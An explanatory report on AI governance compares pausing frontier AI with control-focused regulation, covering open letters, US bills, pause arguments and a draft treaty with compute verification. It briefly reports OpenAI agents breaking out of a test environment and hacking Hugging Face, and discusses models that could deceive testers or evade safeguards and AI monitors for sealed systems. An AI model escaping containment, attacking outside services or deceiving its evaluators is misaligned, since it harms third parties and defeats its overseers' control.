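# Pausing frontier AI or keeping it under control: the two policy positions compared

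## What each side asks for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their development. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of these models. Many researchers, legislators and company executives fear that frontier AI could end in catastrophe, through misuse or because the models slip out of human control, and they want governments to act. Some want development to stop for a set period or until certain conditions hold. Others want it to continue under legal duties such as testing, audits and incident reports, with officials able to step in. The dispute reached the wider public in 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. By late 2026, supporters of both approaches had bills before the US Congress. Intermediate proposals would slow development without halting it, and these have supporters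 inside the AI companies.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the models can do and sets no numerical threshold, since the boundary moves with the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Courts would find either definition hard to apply, so legislators tend to set thresholds in compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review explains. The largest training runs probably passed that threshold in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI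 Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Superintelligence is harder to define. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The campaign group ControlAI defines it as AI that is "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Because the first definition is about ability and the second is about power, a system could plausibly meet only one of them. Each bill in Congress has its own legal definition.

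Automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, is the use of AI models to design, train and improve their successors. It has already begun in part. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, notes that the largest laboratories increasingly use their own systems to run experiments and write code, and proposes that a federal body monitor the practice. One worry is that each improvement could speed up the next. Another is that the public does not always see a laboratory's strongest systems, and Whitesides argues that the federal government has no reliable way to track how quickly they are taking over the research.

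### What a pause would stop, and for how long

People use "pause" for measures that have little in common. To understand a proposal, it helps to ask what would stop, what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would enforce it.

Pause proposals most often target training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" that would block training runs above agreed compute thresholds. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute does not pause AI. Even if the cap were below what companies commonly use, they could still improve their data and algorithms, and their models would keep getting better. For that reason, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict certain AI research as well as compute.

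Other proposals would restrict the supply of chips or the building of data centres, but even supporters of a ban disagree about these. ControlAI opposes data-centre moratoriums because it believes they do nothing about the risk of extinction. A government can also halt release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1 (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The order restricted access to finished models but not the training of new ones.

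Some advocates want the halt now, and others want a warning sign to trigger it. The draft treaty's case against waiting is that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a limit that depends on spotting them may come too late. Companies have generally preferred triggers. Meta, for instance, promised in its safety framework to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk that the company could not mitigate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this part of Meta's policy at 50 per cent. The commitment was clear, but Meta gave too little detail on how development would stop and did not address withdrawing a model already in use. A more basic weakness is that the developer decides whether its own model has reached the trigger.

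How a pause would end has had much less attention than how it would start. Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental treaties for guidance and found none with criteria for winding up the whole agreement; mostly they cover the case of a single state that wants to leave. He then compared the options for AI:

- A pause could have no end date or exit condition, which suits people who think that some kinds of AI should never exist. States would give up a good deal of sovereignty by signing.
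- A fixed term is easy to verify, but it tracks the danger poorly. Companies that expect the restrictions to lapse can spend the term preparing to race again.
- Progress in safety, as judged by a panel of experts for example, tracks the danger best. It is harder to verify, and governments may not want to defer to the panel.
- The parties could agree on restrictions first and leave the exit conditions for a new organisation to write.

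Finke's recommendation combines several of these. The restrictions would run for five years while the new organisation drafts conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so it is roughly the warning signatories would need if an outsider tried to catch up. The Future of Life Institute's petition has no dates. Its signatories want the prohibition to stay until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They do not specify who would judge either condition.

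The enforcer could be the company itself, a national government or the parties to a treaty. Finke distinguishes two kinds of treaty. In the stronger kind, states hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can withhold them to shut down the infrastructure of any state that breaks the treaty. Without such keys, he thinks a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

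### Control-focused governance

Control-focused governance means rules that let development continue but place duties on the developer. The usual tools are risk assessments, tests of dangerous capabilities, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and prompt reports of serious incidents. Many proposals add audits by a third party that the developer does not control. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, relies on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Audits are also among the first provisions cut when a bill meets resistance. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 in response to the bill's opponents.

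The strongest tool is a power to switch a model off. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the AI Kill Switch Act, also from July 2026, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and would let the federal government order a shutdown in the face of catastrophic risk. Such powers are rare. Perez examined forty laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. He notes that American state laws create duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the authority to interrupt a running system. Under such laws, a regulator could learn that a model was dangerous and still have no power to turn it off.

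Control policies can also lead to a pause, because a developer that must pass a safety test before training its next model has to stop if it cannot pass. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz favours such a rule, under which a laboratory that failed testing and safety requirements would suspend frontier training until it could meet them. He had said before the summer's security incidents that a general pause would be premature.

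### Pacing

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. The term spread in July 2026 through *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed within a day or so, and more than 1,300 eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz thinks this condition explains the letter's reach, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the danger.

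The signatories turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the game theory puzzle in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, became open to pacing AI development that month, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

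Critics who want a halt find this much too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter's remedies, security measures and oversight, would not hold once self-improvement was really under way. Perez objects more narrowly that, whatever speed the companies choose, some systems will misbehave while running, and a plan for pacing does not settle who may stop them. The letter also commits its signatories to nothing. The concrete proposals for pacing, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came later.

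Reports of these proposals often blur the difference. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a coordinated way to pause AI development temporarily, or at least slow it. SiliconANGLE reported this under the headline *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

### Misleading names

The word "moratorium" causes the most confusion. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject what almost everyone called the AI moratorium. The measure would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, without pausing AI itself, and tied $42.45 billion of federal broadband money to compliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Meta wanted the measure, and calls it a "pause on state AI legislation".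 Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

So the 99 senators were protecting the states' freedom to regulate AI, and their votes are not evidence for or against a halt to development. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has since come back in a more limited form. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that a House draft of June 2026 would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

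The word "control" can also be confusing. "AI control" refers to a technical research field that studies how to use AI models safely even if the models try to evade their developers' safeguards. ControlAI, despite its name, wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, so it belongs with the supporters of a halt.

### Who stands where

Max Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) is the best-known attempt to sort people into sides. Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, divides those who worry about AI into Camp A, who would "race to superintelligence safely" because they think someone will build it anyway, and Camp B, who would not race at all. He offered the superintelligence petition to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, and none signed. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while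 Camp B favours binding standards like those for new medicines, which nobody may sell until independent experts have approved them.

This division is useful, but it does not match the choice between a pause and control-focused governance, because many people want binding rules without a ban. Several people who replied to Tegmark disliked having to pick a side. One proposed a third group for people who are unsure whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe during it, and who therefore want money and effort to go to both. An OpenAI employee explained that they had not signed because, without an agreed definition of superintelligence, a prohibition would probably push development into secrecy. Another person replied that consensus can work without a statute, citing the 1975 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Camp B is itself divided between those who would never allow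 superintelligence and those who would allow it once it was safe, though both currently want the same thing from governments.

The positions are clearer in Congress. Senators Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, have called for a pause, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Whitesides speaks for members who want targeted rules. In *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), he said Washington too often frames the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether, which he called "a false choice". He is right that there are other options, since most of the bills in Congress fall between the two. But few supporters of a pause want to ban AI altogether. ControlAI targets superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's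 petition begins with praise for what AI tools could do for health and prosperity.

### Four questions for any proposal

Labels settle little, then, and it is more useful to put the same questions to each proposal.

1. Would it work technically? Developers can obey a rule to the letter and the danger can still grow, as it would under a compute cap that better algorithms outrun.
2. Could anyone enforce it? Somebody has to be able to detect a breach, and then has to have the power to act on it, in other countries as well if the rule is international.
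3. Could its backers sell it politically? They need legislators and voters, and for a treaty they need rival governments.
4. How far has it got? A law in force counts for more than a bill in committee, and a bill counts for more than a treaty that only researchers have drafted.

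## The 2023 pause letter and the arguments over stopping

Most arguments about pausing AI go back to an open letter of March 2023, though few people would still defend its exact terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month.

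### The letter and the companies' response

The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also listed many tasks for governments, including setting up regulators dedicated to AI, tracking large pools of compute, making developers liable for harm and funding safety research. A supporter of control-focused governance could agree with most of that list, and the pause was partly meant to make time for it.

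The demand was narrower than many critics assumed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The demand was also vague, because the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested that a threshold of training compute might serve. It also conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months.

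More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). The count later reached 31,810. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text, also signed. But Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to pause, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (2023).

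Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If so, the pause would not have interrupted a GPT-5 training run at the company that had just set the benchmark. By September, Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) compared the letter's effect to that of a starting gun.

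The letter was more successful at changing what people were willing to say. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, though GPT-4 was alarming people at the same time. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the people who wrote the letter had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. The institute adjusted its aims, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, now talked of "slowing down" AI. Its six-month review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), recommended audits, registration of large stocks of compute, and licences that required developers to prove their systems safe.

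### From six months to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute released its next big petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, rather than for a fixed term.

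The coalition was also much broader. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The institute's main site has shown 134,015 signatures, well above the figure on the petition's page.

The 2025 demand is stricter than the letter because it could last forever, but milder because it would not restrict ordinary frontier training until somebody came close to superintelligence. Russell, who signed both, called the 2025 demand "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, expected that no reasonable version would substantially affect AI development for the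 next few years.

The institute has since returned to what companies are doing now. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose text is on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the prohibition and adds a ban on designing systems that can "autonomously self-improve". It also calls for off-switches and independent oversight, so it combines a halt with control-focused rules. In September 2026 the institute's policy director, Brakel, went further in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (2026).

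### What kind of pause?

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. They still could not agree on whether a pause would help. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, reports that the organisers could not find one participant to defend the letter's actual request, although many had signed it. He sorted the alternatives into five groups, running from no pause at all to a total stop. The three in between matter most here:

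- In a simple pause, companies stop for six months or perhaps longer. Most participants thought it would take them that long to prepare their next big training run anyway.
- A surgical pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts only as long as the leader can afford. If China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly less than two years. One leading laboratory could do this alone, but it would have to know both how close the danger was and how big its lead was.
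- A regulatory pause lasts until a competent regulator exists. David Manheim's version resembles the US drug regulator: small systems would get quick approval, while officials tested frontier models for abilities such as hacking or copying themselves.

Alexander expected such a regulator to be far too cautious, as he thinks American nuclear and housing regulators are. He argued that this might be acceptable to anyone who fears extinction. The regulatory pause has a worse problem if models can deceive their testers or do harm from inside the test environment. People who expect this tend to favour a total stop.

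Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the debate anonymously, proposed using test results to trigger the pause. Regulators would set a threshold on standard tests, and a developer whose model reached it would have to stop improving the model's capabilities until the developer had shown that the risk would not arise. One possible test is whether a model can replicate itself without help. The threshold might be completing 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks, each with 80 per cent reliability.

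Shah preferred a conditional pause to an immediate one because safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came. Political will would probably be greater too, because the evidence of danger would be clearer. Companies would also find the rule easier to accept, since they wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. He admitted that a conditional pause is harder to explain, easier to game, and could trigger too late, though a low threshold would reduce this last risk.

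Shah's proposal is good if the tests are good. As mentioned earlier, the superintelligence treaty's drafters doubt that anyone can reliably spot dangerous capabilities in time, and Shah's low threshold only partly answers that doubt. Shah wanted the rule to be law. Companies did adopt measured triggers, but as Meta's framework shows, the developer usually judges its own model.

### Does a pause help safety research?

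The usual argument for a pause is that it would give researchers time to catch up on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One objection is that researchers learn most from advanced models, so pausing their development would also slow alignment research.

Nora Belrose pressed this argument hardest in 2023. According to Alexander, she thought that theorising from before there were interesting AI systems to study, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right, including the rough direction alignment research later took. Belrose also worried that governments would start vetting safety research in case it made models more capable, and that the vetting would badly slow the research.

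Her first point was much stronger in 2023, when the proposal was to stop at GPT-4. A pause on training today would leave researchers with far more capable models to study, and it would not have to stop anyone from running them. Her second point still stands, because any pause that restricts research needs an exemption for safety work, and somebody has to decide what qualifies.

Joe Carlsmith took up the question in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint," part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He works at Anthropic but writes the series in a personal capacity. Carlsmith argues that the most valuable use of a pause would be to let AI systems do alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. Such a pause would have to allow strong models and a lot of compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this is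 the wrong plan. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on changes to biological brains, and he doubts that a pause could last that long.

Waiting also has drawbacks. People die in the meantime, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen first. Safe superintelligence might prevent much of this. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. In that analysis, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls during it. A delay of a few years can be worthwhile, but a decade generally is not, even if the initial chance of dying from superintelligence is 99 per cent.

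Carlsmith roughly estimates how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. On these figures, an extra year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

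The inputs are guesses, but the method is useful because it gives a reason to stop waiting. It is also an argument against very demanding conditions for ending a pause. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would wait for formal proof or near-total agreement that AI is safe, and the 2025 statement's "broad scientific consensus", read strictly, would require nearly as much.

### Does unused compute cause a jump?

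AI improves partly because researchers find better algorithms and partly because chips get better and cheaper. According to the compute-overhang argument, a ban on large training runs would slow algorithmic progress a little, since researchers would have fewer big models on which to test ideas, but it would not slow progress in chips. When the ban ended, companies would rush to train on all the hardware that had accumulated, and the world would get several years' progress at once. Gradual progress seems safer because people can find and fix problems in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

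A six-month pause would create only a small overhang, since only six months of chip improvements would accumulate. The overhang argument is stronger against longer pauses. Matthew Barnett warned in 2023 that an indefinite pause would either collapse, with the worst possible overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it.

Limiting chips as well as training runs would deal with much of this. Plan A, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, would put the supply of new AI chips under joint American and Chinese control. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the compute built since the deal began. Each might hold kill switches for the other's chips, or they might build new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely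 to start a world war. The American ones could be in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese ones in Canada. Either government seems unlikely to agree to this today, but the plan does answer the technical objection.

Another remedy is to avoid a sudden restart. Under Plan A, both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. Carlsmith also dislikes the idea of a single pause followed by a renewed race. He would have developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, which would spread progress out over time.

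Shah also expected progress to be slower by the time of a later pause, which he thought would reduce the overhang. That expectation now looks doubtful because, as Carlsmith notes, AI systems doing AI research could make algorithms improve faster than before.

### Does stopping hand the lead to someone else?

If America paused and China did not, China would catch up. Less cautious companies could also catch up with more cautious ones, because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. The institute answered in 2023 that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That may have been true, but it does not defend a longer pause. Belrose predicted that the least careful researchers would take jobs with laboratories in countries that had not paused, and that illegal laboratories at home would rent computing power abroad.

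Within one country, the solution is a law that binds every company. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, since governments already ban some dangerous research and enforce the bans reasonably well. Between countries, it has to be a mutual pause. In Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), an imaginary supporter repeatedly proposes a deal with China to an opponent whose only objection is that China would not stop. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter says, and quotes the campaign group PauseAI, whose main demand is a treaty that China would also have to sign.

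Some readers found this unfair to opponents. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 427* that he accepts there are good objections and was complaining that he seldom hears them. The better objections are that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and then cheat. The answer to the second depends on whether inspectors could detect the cheating.

Carlsmith also questions the assumption that each side must want to race. The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model. He gives an example with two countries:

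- If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent.
- If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and your rival dominates whatever world survives.
- If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent.

If you expect your rival to rush, you should rush too, because 50 per cent is better than 60. But if you expect your rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but any hunter who expects the others to wander off does better to chase a hare alone. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each side expects, so leaders who insist that the other side will never stop can help bring that about.

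The example works only if both governments believe the numbers. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that thinks the risk of extinction is negligible has no reason to hold back. He also thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that some kinds of restraint could help authoritarian states overtake democracies.

Carlsmith estimates how long a developer that cheated on a pause would take to catch up with a leader that stopped. He cites research by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A cheat with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a tenfold gain in efficiency, or a little over three halvings, so it would draw level in just over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need about four and a half years. The plausible range for each halving is five to fourteen months, so the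 cheat with a tenth of the compute might need anything from about seventeen months to nearly four years. A pause would probably also slow research on algorithms, since experiments need compute, but automating that research could speed it up.

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for at least a few years. But he thinks a pause lasting decades could fail because algorithms are hard to police.

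### How long to wait, and who decides

Alexander's views have moved in the same direction. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he backs a slowdown agreed with China, though he wrote some of the plan's text and so is not a neutral judge. Under the plan, companies would keep training new models in monitored data centres during the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. Nobody could be sure that the systems were trustworthy, so the plan relies on keeping them in sealed data centres, with AI models from other companies and countries monitoring them.

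He also explains why the slowdown should not last too long. Arms-control agreements tend to break down. For example, Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a good search for existing chips would miss about 1.5 per cent of them. A country that hid those chips could eventually build something dangerous, though the group thinks this would take more than a decade. That is much longer than Carlsmith's figure of four and a half years for a cheat with 1 per cent of the leader's compute, but Carlsmith's cheat only has to match a leader that has stopped, while the group's has to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

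Advanced AI is now expected much sooner than it was in 2023. In his survey that year, Alexander cited a forecasting tool that put the arrival of transformative AI at around 2040 without any pause, and said that drastic limits on compute could delay it to 2070 at most. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A aims to delay superintelligence until about 2040. A pause also seems less far-fetched than it did. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post of August 2026, describes a pause or slowdown as "pretty likely" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Its author had favoured a pause, but became warier of one after talking to another researcher.

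Restarting would be harder than Shah's 2023 proposal suggests, at least between rival countries. Within one country, a developer could show its safety case, meaning its evidence that a model is safe, to a regulator that keeps trade secrets confidential. But an international body would have staff from rival states. If an American company had to explain its methods to inspectors who might pass them to Beijing, the United States would expect to lose its lead in algorithms, and secret projects elsewhere could use the leaked methods. Carlsmith sees no easy solution. Governments could share everything, which the leading country would strongly oppose, or ban further development outright, which would leave no way to approve a safe system.

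Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but no comparable neutral body exists above the great powers. An international pause might therefore end with all frontier development in one joint project, or with one country using military superiority to stop everyone else. Quintin Pope had raised a related fear in the 2023 debate, when he opposed rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few supposedly safer companies. Carlsmith still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, because an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with too much power, and a pause would give everyone else time to prepare.

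## A treaty to halt superintelligence and how it would be verified

To pause together, two rival powers would have to agree on what each must stop doing and how the other could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a draft treaty that tries to specify both. Many of its fifteen articles are modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not exist yet and that many of its numbers are best guesses. Two of them have since written further papers on verification, so much of the evidence that a halt is feasible comes from people who want one.

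### Who joins and what they give up

The United States and China would join first and run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council. The Council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that did the daily work. The drafters start with these two because they lead AI development and neither could stop for long alone. If only the United States paused, the drafters estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs more members, and its main incentive for joining is that only members could buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

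The limits on training have three tiers:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to hand over their code and data for review and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing before the run began.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train without permission.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, would have exceeded the limit. The drafters set it this low partly because better algorithms will keep getting more out of the same compute.

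People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This is now the most outdated part of the draft. In August 2025 the drafters thought existing models could not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. A year later one of the drafters, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. If so, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which is the kind of invasive checking the drafters had hoped to avoid.

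### Counting the chips

Verification depends on knowing where the chips are. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, and any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so it would be a poor way to break the ban.

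The count would go as follows:

1. Each government finds the clusters on its own territory. It orders owners to report them and compares the reports with chip makers' sales records. It can also interview technicians and send police after smugglers.
2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, it brings the clusters into declared facilities and gives the technical body a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It updates the register every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.
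3. Rival governments check the register. Satellites look for large buildings, power lines and waste heat, and inspectors visit anything suspicious. The drafters suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could conceal one.
4. Monitors follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. A broken chip stays on the register until officials certify its destruction.

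Governments already have nearly all the tools they would need to verify such a treaty. New chips should be the easiest to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

Existing chips are harder to find, especially in small clusters. The drafters think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is therefore well below the cluster size they are confident anyone could detect. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

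Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, give more reassuring figures. They estimate that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification hardware would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But the drafters point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips. The remaining 1 per cent of a very large stock could still be enough for a serious project.

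### Auditing the data centres

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine whether the chips are being used for training, which creates or changes a model, or inference, which means running a finished one. Under the draft, the operator would declare each job, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check the declarations. Cameras would film the hardware, and meters would record its power use, heat and network traffic. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. This allows inference but makes large-scale training impractical, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. If none of this satisfied the inspectors, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

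Cameras, meters and resident inspectors already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and American nuclear plants have had full-time government inspectors since 1978. Nobody yet has a chip that can report on its own use and resist tampering by a government. The drafters think developing one would take two to five years, and retrofitting existing chips would take another year or two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* likewise singles out hardware changes as not ready to deploy.

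A treaty signed now would therefore rely on human inspectors. Foreign inspectors would have to work inside commercial data centres, or the chips would stay off and their owners would lose the income. Military data centres are a bigger problem, because many contain more than 16 H100-equivalents and militaries don't want a rival's officials inside. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get countries to sign, but a suspicious government would expect any cheating by its rival to happen at secret military sites.

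### Checking a ban on research

Limits on compute would stop working if algorithms kept improving, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually an ordinary computer might be enough to train a dangerous model. So the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, along with methods for spreading training across many small sites and the design of better AI chips. Work on applications such as drug discovery or self-driving cars could continue. A division of the technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor.

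This ban would be much harder to check, because a lot of useful research leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites Peter Barnett, another of the drafters, who found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to create about half of the new algorithms in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is less than the treaty lets anyone own without supervision.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify compliance with the treaty. The government would require known AI companies to declare themselves and accept auditors. AI tools would scan each company's code for forbidden work, and five or more employees from different divisions would sign statements that none was under way. Inspectors could also interview researchers. The drafters think the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so it might be feasible to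 keep track of most of the critical ones.

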